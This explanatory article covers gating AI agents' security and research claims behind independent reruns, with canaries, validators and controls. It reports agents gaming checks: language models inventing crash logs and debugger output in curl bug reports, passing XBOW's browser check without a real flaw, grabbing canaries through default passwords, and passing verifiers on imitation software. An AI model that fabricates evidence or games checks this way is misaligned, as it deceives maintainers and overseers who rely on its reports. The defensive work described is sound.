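# Reproducing an AI agent's findings before they are reported

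## What reproduction before reporting means, and why it was proposed

Reproduction before reporting is a rule for handling claims made by autonomous AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use other programs to carry out a task with little supervision. When an agent claims to have found a security flaw, a bug or an experimental result, the claim is not reported until something other than the agent has repeated the steps and obtained the claimed effect. This step is called a reproduction gate. Interest in such gates grew because agents now produce claims far faster than people can check them, and because a false claim from a language model often looks just like a true one.

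The maintainers of curl, a free program and code library for moving data across the internet, met the problem early. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg counted 73 real vulnerabilities among 477 submissions over several years, or 15.4%. By early July 2025 the share for that year had dropped to about 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about a fifth of that year's submissions as what he calls AI slop, meaning confidently worded, well-formatted reports in which a language model describes flaws that don't exist.

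Some of the slop reports contained made-up evidence as well as misreadings of the code. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) described one report with debugging output for functions that do not exist, along with made-up memory addresses and register states (registers are small storage slots in a processor whose contents a debugger prints after a crash). In the slides *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, dated 1 February 2026, Stenberg (2026) examined a similar report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up.

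A report could even include everything a careful reader would ask for. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), submitted to curl in May 2025 through the reporting platform HackerOne, included instructions for building a malicious server, a script to launch the attack, a guide to analysing the crash and a rule for detecting such attacks on a network. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output". curl closed the report as not applicable, and it is on Stenberg's public list of slop. A language model can write a plausible crash log as easily as a plausible sentence, so closer reading is a poor way to test a report like this one.

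A team of seven, most of whom work on curl part-time, still had to triage each report, checking whether it was real, new and serious. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four of them between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in twenty was genuine, so by that estimate the team spent between 30 and 240 hours on triage for every real vulnerability it received.

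In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop, and compared the volume of such reports to a denial-of-service attack. Bans did little, since a banned user can open a new account. The following January, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, soon called a mistake. Reports returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but without the rewards.

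Stenberg writes in the blog post *"ignore the slop"* that invented reports have practically disappeared from curl's queue since spring 2026 and that a flood of mostly accurate ones has replaced them. The rule he drew from the earlier period, that people should never report a bug they do not understand and cannot reproduce, still applies. It is hard to enforce as advice to strangers on the internet, but a reproduction gate enforces it automatically.

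### From claim to report

According to NIST, the US standards institute, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program's own glossary also requires that someone can exploit the weakness. The program gives each vulnerability an identifier, a CVE number, so that two parties can be sure they mean the same flaw. Projects set their own rules for which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Under curl's disclosure policy, for example, a bug that lets a malicious server crash the program but do nothing worse is probably not a vulnerability.

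In a gate, a finding goes through seven stages: claim, evidence package, clean environment, rerun, oracle, verdict and report. The claim has to be specific enough that a rerun could show it is false. "This parser looks unsafe" is too vague to test, but anyone with the software could check the claim "this input makes version 2.3 return another user's file" by running the input.

The claim comes with an evidence package, which contains the inputs, code, environment and expected result that others need to reproduce it. For a vulnerability, the main item is a proof of concept, a program or input meant to show that someone can trigger the flaw. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks for a stand-alone script that the security team can build and run. If the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to write it themselves, because they need it to see the flaw and later to test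 the fix. For a computed result, the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a standard reference, asks researchers to provide the input data, study methods and computational environment, plus intermediate results for any step that is random and will not repeat exactly.

The environment must be clean because an agent alters the machine it works on. It installs packages, changes settings and leaves files behind, and any of these may be the real cause of what it saw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 Black Hat talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, showed a simpler mistake. An agent that could run commands to confirm its suspicions made a quoting error, so its command read the password file on its own machine. The agent took the contents as evidence that it had broken into the target, so its own test made the false positive more convincing instead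 of removing it.

A separate program, the validator, therefore does the rerun and applies the oracle. The oracle is the rule that decides from the run's output whether the claimed effect occurred. This rule is hard to write because, although a crash is easy to detect, many attacks don't cause one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, point out that a database attack may return a normal-looking page while leaking data, and that a bypassed login may look like an ordinary login. An oracle that only searches the output for a particular phrase can also match by coincidence. Liu and colleagues count a reproduction as successful only if the proof of concept triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version, leaves evidence that anyone can observe, and fails on a version without the flaw.

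Two invented cases show the stages side by side. The vulnerability case uses a canary, which is a secret, hard-to-guess string planted where only a successful attack could read it.

| Stage | A vulnerability | An experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A certain web request makes version 2.3 of an application return private files | A new training schedule raises an image classifier's accuracy from 91% to 93% |
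| Evidence package | The request, the exact version and its settings, the expected response | Code for both schedules, data, software versions, random seeds, both accuracy figures |
| Clean environment | A fresh copy of the application, with a canary in a private file | A fresh machine with none of the agent's saved models or logs |
| Rerun | The validator sends the request | The validator trains and tests both classifiers |
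| Oracle | Does the response contain the canary? | Is the gain within half a point of the claimed two points? |
| Verdict | Reproduced, not reproduced, or the run failed | Reproduced, not reproduced, or the run failed |
| Report | The maintainers receive the claim with the package and the log | The paper states the result with the package and the log |

The verdict needs its third value for cases such as a missing library stopping the run. The validator has then learned nothing about the claim, so recording a failure to reproduce would be wrong. The experiment's half-point tolerance also needs to be set before the run. Otherwise, whoever reads the output can widen the tolerance until the result falls within it.

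The table includes experiments because agents now do research as well as hunt for bugs. An AI scientist is a system that proposes, runs and writes up experiments with little or no human help. The best-known is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It generates ideas and discards those too close to published papers. It then writes and runs the code, keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and uses its notes and plots to fill in a conference paper template. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the manuscript. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a machine-learning workshop. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

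That last stage reviews the paper without rerunning its experiments. When the human team picked the three manuscripts for the workshop trial, they did check that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations, errors in the experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Any of these can lead to fabrication in the broad sense, which is a mismatch, intended or not, between what a paper reports and what its data, code or runs support. A table of accuracies from a run that never took place is the research counterpart of the invented crash in the curl example. The AI Scientist works only on computational experiments, so a gate could in principle rerun all of them.

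### What "running it again" can mean

The National Academies note that disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Their report uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. It helps to name the activity instead. Re-execution is running the original code again. Re-implementation is writing new code from the description of a method and comparing the results. Testing the conclusion on new data goes further, because it does not use the original sample.

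Each kind of check can expose errors that the others miss. Suppose the classifier in the table gained its two extra points because some test images were mistakenly included in the training data. Re-execution will return 93% again because it repeats the mistake. A programmer who re-implements the method from its description will probably not repeat it, and the gain will disappear. If instead the code is sound but the new schedule happens to suit these particular test images, re-execution and re-implementation will both reproduce the gain, and only a test on new images will show that the conclusion was too broad. Re-execution is good at catching numbers that no run produced, which was the most common problem in the reports that exasperated curl's maintainers.

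In security, re-implementation can mean writing a new proof of concept from a description of a vulnerability. The system that Liu and colleagues built does this from the text of a CVE entry. It reproduced 82.9% of 387 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, but only 54.3% of 230 in a more varied set covering three programming languages. All of these vulnerabilities were already on record as real, so a failure to rebuild an attack from its description is rather weak evidence that the claim was false. It is considerably stronger evidence if the reporter's own proof of concept fails when re-run in the environment the reporter specified.

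### The arithmetic of rare flaws

An alternative that takes less work is to skip the rerun and ask a language model whether each finding is real. Dolan-Gavitt reported very high false positive rates with this approach, and used a textbook quiz to explain why even a good judge would give disappointing results. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is 99% accurate, meaning it flags 99% of the sick and clears 99% of the healthy. If you test positive, how likely is it that you are ill?

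Take a million people. A hundred are ill, and the test flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1% of those, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 people with a positive result, 99 are ill, which is just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of cases that are real), s is the share of real cases that the test flags, and f is the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. With p = 0.0001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.01, precision is 0.0098.

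For nine in ten positives to be right, the test could flag only 11 healthy people alongside the 99 sick people it catches. With 999,900 healthy people tested, that is a false positive rate of about 1 in 90,000, some 900 times lower than the original test's 1 in 100. Catching more of the sick people hardly helps. If the test found every sick person but still flagged 1% of healthy people, 0.99% of its positives would be right instead of 0.98%.

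Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the reasoning from the same medical example to software that watches a network for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, twenty of them produced by two intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and he expected that by then the person on duty would have stopped responding to alarms. The maintainers of curl face a similar danger, because their real reports are buried among false ones.

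The figure of one in 10,000 is an illustration, though, not a measured frequency of vulnerabilities. The base rate depends on what one counts. Among all the functions in a mature program, real flaws may well be that rare. Among the reports that reached curl in the first half of 2025, about one in twenty was genuine. At that base rate, about 84% of the reports that the same 99% test accepted would be genuine. Raising that share to 90% would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 170. False positives are therefore the biggest problem for a gate that comes directly after the agent and has to judge every suspicion it raises.

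Requiring several models, or several runs of one model, to agree reduces false positives less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because judges that share training data and read the same misleading code tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, three judges that were each 99% accurate would all wrongly flag only one harmless case in a million. A canary avoids this problem because an agent, however persuasive, has almost no chance of guessing a long random string. This is why Dolan-Gavitt's company, XBOW, has agents supply evidence and ordinary code check it. The remaining false positives come from flaws in the setup or the oracle, or from software that is meant to hand out the file in question.

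Published figures often confuse false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a tool wrongly reports, while precision is the share of its findings that are real. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) credits the coding agent Claude Code with 46 real vulnerabilities, a "true positive rate" of 14% and a "false positive rate" of 86%. A true positive rate is a share of real cases and a false positive rate is a share of harmless ones, so the two would not normally add up to 100%. These do because both are shares of the findings, which makes the 14% precision. Forty-six real findings at 14% imply roughly 330 findings in all, about 280 of them false. If the agent had examined 100,000 harmless functions to produce them, its false positive rate would have been about 0.3%, but reviewers would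 still have had the same 330 or so findings to read. A later benchmark, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), scores tools on precision and on recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds.

Lu and colleagues use the term "false positive rate" correctly, and their results show how much it can differ from the share of acceptances that are wrong. On papers from 2025, their automated reviewer had a false positive rate of 52%, meaning it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Because the conference had accepted about 44% of the papers in the sample, a little over half of the reviewer's acceptances were correct. If only one paper in a hundred deserved acceptance, fewer than 2% of acceptances by a reviewer with the same false positive rate would be correct.

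### Where opinions divide

Rerunning the evidence before reporting would have stopped the invented crashes reported to curl. People disagree about what else a successful rerun proves and what other checks are needed. Dolan-Gavitt's talk represents the view that a working exploit, confirmed by ordinary code, should be enough to accept a finding. Others also want controls, and accept a run only if the effect disappears with harmless input (a negative control) and on a repaired version of the software (a patched counterfactual). Many maintainers think that people who know the software should decide whether a finding matters, using the project's threat model, which states the attackers and misuses it undertakes to defend against. In research, some also argue that a claim needs a checked record linking each reported number to the run that produced it, because rerunning the final code reveals little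 about how anyone arrived at it.

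## The view that a machine-checked exploit should decide

An agent that hunts for vulnerabilities is wrong most of the time. If a maintainer has to check every claim, each extra attempt adds to the maintainer's work. A program that reliably rejects wrong claims can check thousands of them overnight, and nobody has to read the failures. This difference is the starting point of the case for letting ordinary, non-AI code decide whether a vulnerability reported by an agent is real. Dolan-Gavitt argued in the summary of the Black Hat talk that, with good enough validators, the agent can make any number of attempts without creating more work for people.

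Repeated attempts make a mediocre agent useful only if the judge checking them hardly ever accepts a wrong one. Suppose an agent finds a certain flaw in 2% of its attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the same agent makes 100 attempts on an application without the flaw, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A canary comes close to the reliability needed. XBOW uses long unique identifiers, and the common random kind contains 122 random bits, so a blind guess has about one chance in 5 × 10^36 of being right.

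In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt advises security researchers "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". The advice is provisional, since the talk also says that models might one day be able to verify vulnerabilities by checking their own work. It mentions that models from Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way.

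### Crashes as proof

Long before language models could look for vulnerabilities, security researchers preferred findings that came with a working trigger. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for it to crash, so each finding comes with the input that caused it. Static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and someone has to investigate the warnings it produces. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, see this difference as a major reason why fuzzing has been adopted much more widely.

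They applied the same preference to language models in Naptime, a framework they announced in June 2024. One of its five design principles is "Perfect Verification", which means choosing tasks where a program can check a proposed solution with certainty. The agent gets a tool for browsing the code, a Python environment for building inputs and a debugger for running the target. When it reports success, a separate controller checks whether the success condition, typically a crash, has occurred.

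Crashes alone are an unreliable oracle, because many memory errors do not cause one. A program that writes past the end of a buffer, a fixed block of memory, may overwrite something unimportant and carry on, or fail much later in an unrelated place. Glazunov and Brand therefore compile the target with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to the program's memory accesses, puts forbidden zones around each block, and stops the program with a report as soon as it touches one. An error that might have gone unnoticed then crashes the program on every rerun.

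They tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that contains small programs with deliberate flaws. On its buffer overflow tasks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 with one attempt per task, 0.96 with ten and 0.99 with twenty. As in the argument about repeated guessing, twenty attempts are useful because the controller can pick out the one that worked.

In a second set of tasks, the controller was right each time it reported a crash, but some of the crashes did not come from the intended memory error. Many of the test programs contained an assertion, a line that deliberately aborts the program when some condition does not hold, and ordinary malformed input could trigger it. When Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

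Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2024, Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The team gave the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed.

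The agent began with a vague theory. Its first test failed because the build lacked an extension the test needed, so it rewrote the test around a different feature and eventually crashed the program, through a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. Its explanation of the flaw became much more accurate after the crash, so running the program helped the agent understand the flaw as well as prove it.

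This crash, too, was a failed assertion. The team had given the agent a debugging build, and release builds leave the assertion out. The researchers studied the code and worked out that a release build would carry on and write to memory just below a buffer, which an attacker could probably exploit. A failed assertion had been a distraction in the benchmark but pointed to a real vulnerability in SQLite, and people had to read the code to tell the difference. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The team then fuzzed SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without rediscovering the flaw.

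DARPA, the US military's research agency, required a working trigger in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) define in *SoK* as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash. The final in August 2025 ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities.

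The scoring penalized wrong submissions. A system that was right 90% of the time on a challenge lost almost none of its points there, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These penalties were mild, but they determined which team came second. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, then lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind. Only 61.8% of Theori's proofs of vulnerability were accurate, mostly because it submitted bursts of invalid ones on a few challenges. Even a finding that comes with a trigger needs to be rerun by someone other than the finder.

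The competition also revealed a problem with the argument that extra attempts do no harm. After its main scheduling machine crashed, one team's system produced only proofs of the same vulnerability, more than 1,200 of them. Even if all of them were valid, a maintainer would want only one. Every finalist had software to remove duplicates, for instance by comparing the sequence of function calls that led to each crash. Without this step, duplicate proofs would burden maintainers much as failed ones do.

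Repairs were harder to verify by machine than discoveries. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated vulnerability repair, reports that the organisers validated submitted patches by hand after the competition. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only with its own proof of vulnerability. This rule held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, so in the final the organisers tested patches against the proofs from all teams. Three of the finalists' systems could write patches for flaws they had not triggered. This was an early sign that strictly requiring a trigger excludes some real findings.

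### Canaries and replayed evidence

Attacks on web applications often don't cause a crash, so XBOW's validators check for other effects. Some test whether the agent has obtained a planted secret, and others replay evidence that the agent supplies.

XBOW tests whether an attacker can read private files or run commands on the server by planting a canary in a file outside the folder that the web server publishes. For SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field, it puts the canary in a database table. For server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to fetch addresses that outsiders can't reach, it puts the canary on a small web server that it sets up on the target's internal network.

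XBOW's customers can also plant canaries themselves. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes a fourth type for places specific to the application, such as a setting that only an administrator should see. When a test begins, the testing system receives only the canary's location and its SHA-256 hash. A hash is a short value computed from the secret, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the secret. XBOW can therefore tell its agents where to look and check what they bring back without giving them the canary.

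The rest of the instructions are mostly about keeping the secret from leaking. Customers should keep canaries out of logs, error messages and any source code they share, and replace them after each test. They should also check before the test that the canary is where they think it is. The example of an application-specific canary seems inconsistent with the advice to store a long random identifier, because it is an ordinary administrator's email address, which an agent might well guess.

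XBOW can't plant a secret in a stranger's live website, so it relies on evidence instead. To prove cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a message box appears and belongs to the target's site. For an open redirect, a link on a trusted site that secretly leads elsewhere, the validator checks that the browser starts at the target and ends at a domain XBOW has chosen.

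The check for cache poisoning is more elaborate. In this attack, an odd request makes a shared cache store an error page and serve it to later visitors. The validator first sends the normal request ten times and discards responses that vary on their own. It then sends the altered request, which should return an error, and repeats the normal request, which should return the stored error. A random marker in the requests keeps the test separate from the cached copy that real visitors receive.

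Dolan-Gavitt sorts validators by whether they need the target's cooperation and how far the process runs without a person. The table lists the main groups.

| Check | Cooperation from the target | Automation | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries in a server file, a database or an internal web server | Needed | Full | Large scans of open-source software |
| Canaries in other users' private data or administrator pages | Depends on the location | Someone plants them by hand | Targeted searches |
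| Replay of cross-site scripting, open redirects and cache poisoning | Not needed | Full | Bug bounties |
| Rule-of-thumb checks for file reads, SQL injection and server-side request forgery | Not needed | Full | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false positives |

In the second row, a tester who can open two accounts can plant a secret in one and attack from the other without the owner's help, but planting a secret on an administrator's page requires the owner's access. File reads and SQL injection appear in the table twice because they are easier to prove when the owner cooperates. On a machine that XBOW controls, the agent has to return an unguessable string, but on an outside website the validator has to infer the flaw from the site's behavior.

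A database delay is a good example of such an inference. Suppose an agent claims that a search form is open to SQL injection. In Dolan-Gavitt's example, the validator asks for two requests, one that should make the database pause for 1 second and one that should make it pause for 5. It sends both itself and times the replies. Say the page normally takes 0.4 seconds. If the claim is true, the replies should arrive after about 1.4 and 5.4 seconds, and subtracting one from the other removes the page's own speed:

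(0.4 + 5) − (0.4 + 1) = 4 seconds

If the form is harmless and the server is overloaded, both replies might take around 6 seconds. A validator that looked for a single 5-second delay would accept the claim, even though the difference between the two reply times would be close to zero. Response times vary, so the rule needs a tolerance, such as accepting differences from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. Replies after 1.6 and 5.3 seconds would pass because they differ by 3.7 seconds, while replies after 2.9 and 3.1 seconds would fail. A random stall of about four seconds on the second request could still produce a false positive, but the validator can guard against this by repeating the pair of requests several times.

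In this method, the agent adapts its requests to the application, and the validator runs a fixed check. If the application expects input in an unusual encoding, an agent can work that out and encode both requests, where a traditional scanner with a fixed list of inputs might fail. The validator only measures time, so it doesn't have to handle the encoding. Requesting a pause is also safe on a system in use. *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (Ciccone, 2026) explains that XBOW tests for SQL injection with such a command so that it doesn't have to download or change any data.

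### A hundred attacks of each kind

XBOW tried the approach at scale on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages called images. It scraped about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely each was to hold a realistic web application, based on download counts, stars, image size and last update date. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to assess whether the contents looked like a mature web application and whether the planned attacks made sense against it.

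The team then planted canaries in the selected images, which numbered in the thousands according to the talk's summary. It attacked each image 100 times for file reads and command execution, 100 times for cross-site scripting and 100 times for server-side request forgery. If the application used a database, the team also attacked it 100 times for SQL injection. With 300 or 400 attacks per image, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would have produced three or four false alarms for every image with no vulnerabilities.

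By the time of the talk in August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers. About 650 more were waiting for someone to report them. Dolan-Gavitt remarked that the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them the reports. The maintainers of MapProxy, a map server, had still not replied 90 days after XBOW reported a flaw that let outsiders read any file.

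The 22 CVE numbers are a poor measure of how many findings were real, since most of the others were still pending. The breakdown by type is more useful for judging the method. Cross-site scripting made up about 52% of the reports and open redirects another 9%, and XBOW proves both kinds of flaw by replaying evidence in a browser. SQL injection accounted for a single report. The reliability of most of these findings therefore depends on how carefully XBOW wrote its browser checks, more than on the near-impossibility of guessing a canary. Agents found ways to satisfy some of those checks without a real flaw.

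Canaries also had problems, caused by the test setup. Many images ship with a default administrator password, and until the team changed these passwords, agents logged in as administrator and collected the secret. Agents were also good at attacking internal services that the setup had exposed by accident, so the team learned to open only the network ports that the application needed. In both cases the agent obtained the canary but did not demonstrate a vulnerability in the application's own code.

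### Generated verifiers and observed effects

XBOW's staff write a validator for each class of vulnerability. CVE-GENIE, the system in Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, has a language model write one for each individual vulnerability. Its agents start from a published CVE entry, rebuild the vulnerable version of the software and write an exploit. Another agent then writes a verifier, a script that prepares the test, runs the exploit, which it may not alter, and prints a set phrase called a flag if it detects the expected effect. A simple program, the flag checker, runs the verifier and exploit together. If the verifier fails or the flag does not appear, the flag checker sends the verifier back for revision, up to five times. A last agent, the critic, then reviews the verifier's logic.

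The flag sits in the verifier script and only reports the script's verdict, whereas a canary is hidden in the target. The verdict is only as good as the rule the model wrote. For example, deeply nested input could crash sqlparse, a Python library. The first verifier for this flaw only searched the output for the name of the expected error, which any program can print. After the critic objected, the second version checked that the vulnerable release was installed and that the error came from the right file in the library. This was a clear improvement, but the second version also loaded the exploit into the verifier's own process, where a program written to cheat could tamper with the check.

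Some of the verifiers test for effects that no crash detector could detect. One vulnerability let anyone delete data from an application without logging in. Its verifier created a dataset, ran the exploit without logging in, and then checked whether the dataset was still in the database.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Ullah and colleagues also found that agents which failed to install the real software sometimes built a simplified imitation and worked on that. A second model reviewed the logs to catch this, but the agents often failed to correct it even after five rounds of feedback. Passing a verifier on an imitation proves nothing about the original software. Critic agents also decide whether to accept the exploit and the verifier. CVE-GENIE's results therefore depend on a language model's judgement at three points, and a model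 largely decides what to test even though ordinary code runs the test.

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Ulysses, that attacks web applications and uses no model to judge whether an exploit worked. It accepts an exploit only if a separate program detects one of eight effects on the server: reading a file, creating a file, reading a database record, changing a database record, bypassing a login, gaining administrator rights, sending data out or running commands. The checking program plants the secrets, holds the correct values and reports to the agent only whether a submission matches, so the agent can use a rejection to improve its next attempt.

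The design also puts the agent on one host and the application and checking program on another. To prove that it can run commands, the agent has to make the application connect to a listener, a program that waits for incoming connections. Network rules stop the agent from contacting the listener directly, so any connection that arrives must have come from the application.

Oke and colleagues measured how agents perform without such a check. They ran two scanners on small synthetic web programs with known answers, and the scanners' warnings were 48% and 54% precise. When agents investigated those warnings and decided for themselves which exploits had worked, precision fell to 42% for the full system and 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. The researchers suggest that agents trust their own reasoning too much when they can't observe an exploit's effect.

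For example, an exploit script printed in the paper has its own test for success, which accepts any reply other than the application's failure message, so a page about an unrelated problem would pass. The independent listener makes this mistake harmless.

Oke and colleagues give a precision of 100% "by construction" for Ulysses with its checking program. The figure follows from the rule that only observed effects count, and they did not measure it separately. They point out that the check confirms that the effect happened but not which flaw caused it, so an exploit for a different vulnerability with the same effect would pass too. When they want to reproduce a particular flaw, they therefore also compare the request with the location and type of attack in the published advisory.

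On 25 real vulnerabilities in web applications, Ulysses produced verified exploits for ten when it had the advisory's description and for four when it had to find the flaw unaided. The same check applied in both conditions, so the difference lies in finding the flaw. With a strict check, an agent can safely make many guesses, but at least one of them still has to be right.

### What the checks cannot settle

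Dolan-Gavitt describes a kind of false positive that even a perfect canary can produce. Many home storage devices have web interfaces designed to let the owner read every file. An agent that fetches a canary through such an interface has proved that it can read the file, but the software is working as intended. Running the exploit again will give the same result. Whether the access is a flaw depends on what the application is supposed to allow, which the validator cannot observe.

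For the same reason, flaws in business logic are hard to check automatically. With these flaws, every part of the program works as written, but the rules let someone do what they should not, such as approve their own refund. Dolan-Gavitt also lists insecure direct object references, where a user sees someone else's record by changing a number in a request. This is a serious leak if the record is an invoice but harmless if it is a public profile, and the two requests can look identical.

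Canaries can detect some of these flaws if a person first decides which information is private. XBOW's team planted secrets by hand in Redmine, a project management application, and an agent found a way around its permission checks. As a rule of thumb, Dolan-Gavitt says, hand-planted canaries work for flaws that break confidentiality, because the secret leaking is itself the harm. A self-approved refund reveals no secret, but one could write a check for it, as Ullah and colleagues' system did for the deleted dataset, once somebody has stated that users must not approve their own refunds. The talk describes agents that could plant such canaries themselves as future work.

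XBOW has not relied only on non-AI checks either. *The Road to Top 1*, its account of its 2025 bug bounty campaign, describes validators that sometimes used a language model and sometimes custom code. A year later, according to Ciccone, most of the checks were deterministic, but the validators for complex business logic compared findings with a generated threat model. XBOW puts findings it cannot definitively exploit in a separate category labeled informational.

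## The view that a successful run needs controls

A run can show the expected effect even when the claim behind it is false. The check may accept a sign that has other possible causes, or the agent may have found a way to pass the check without the claim being true. In either case, repeating the run gives the same wrong answer. People who want controls therefore don't consider a successful run sufficient, and they also remove the supposed cause to see whether the effect goes away.

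A negative control replaces the attack with an ordinary input, and a patched counterfactual replaces the software with a repaired version. Suppose an agent reports that a malformed image crashes a picture viewer. If an ordinary image also crashes it, the malformed part of the image probably isn't causing the crash, and the viewer may be badly installed. If the malformed image still crashes the viewer after the repair, the crash probably comes from something other than the reported flaw.

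### How models passed XBOW's browser check

XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting opens a web address that the agent supplies and checks for a message box belonging to the target's site. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which a model passed this check without finding a flaw.

On one of them, the team had forgotten to check the scheme, the part of an address before the colon that tells the browser how to handle the rest. Most addresses lead to a page, but some are small scripts that the browser runs. The model submitted one of these, so the message box came from the address rather than from the target's site.

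Another failure arose because the team had switched off the browser's same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from interfering with another site. The model found that it could then "rewrite history", in the slides' words. A page can normally change the address that the browser shows for it only to another address on the same site. The validator relied on this limit because it took the site's name from the browser. Without the limit, a page of the model's choosing could apparently pass for a page on the target.

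The remaining mistake was accepting weaker evidence. Some websites have firewalls that block requests containing the usual command for a message box, so XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's console, a log meant for developers. Ordinary pages often write to the console, sometimes including text from the page's address, so the expected message can appear there without any of the attacker's code running.

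Simple controls would probably have exposed all three. With the target offline, an address that is itself a script still produces its message box, and a page that only uses the target's name most likely does too. For the console, the validator could send plain text instead of the script. If the plain text also appears in the log, the message doesn't show that the site runs visitors' code.

The validator can also choose the test after the agent submits its evidence. For flaws that let outsiders read files, Dolan-Gavitt compared two designs. In one, the agent submits a web request that returns the server's password file. In the other, it submits a script that fetches any file from the server by name, so the validator can request one the agent did not expect. Requiring the script produces fewer false positives but misses more real flaws.

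### An audit of published proofs of concept

XBOW's three cases are anecdotes from one company. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audits published research in which language models or agents validate real vulnerabilities, to measure how often apparent reproductions survive controls. Chen fixed the procedure in advance, searched for papers from January 2023 to August 2026, and narrowed 815 records to 104 papers. Only 59 of them still had publicly available code or data.

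Chen tried to run the published material of 18 papers. Ten completed their own workflow on a clean machine, and one more did after Chen installed missing packages. The other seven did not complete, mostly because their lists of required packages were missing or unusable, or because they depended on outside services or datasets.

The main part of the audit covers a benchmark of 102 known vulnerabilities that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino built with the help of a language model and published in 2025. Each case has a folder with a script that builds the software and runs the attack, and a declared result, which is a pass for 71 cases and a failure for 31. Before running anything, Chen found that 58 of the 102 scripts name a different CVE number from their folder. Some of these scripts test a different vulnerability, which an oracle that only looks for a success message would not detect. For example,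 the script in the folder for CVE-2021-28878 tests CVE-2021-31162.

Chen then graded the runs on a ladder of evidence.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate signal | Does the run finish and leave a sign of a vulnerability, such as a crash report or a success message? | 34 of 87 runs |
| Matching effect | Does the signal fit the effect that Chen wrote down beforehand from the public description of the flaw? | 23 of 34 signals |
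| Negative control | Does the signal disappear with harmless input? | Of 19 cases, 9 disappeared, 7 persisted and 3 gave no answer |
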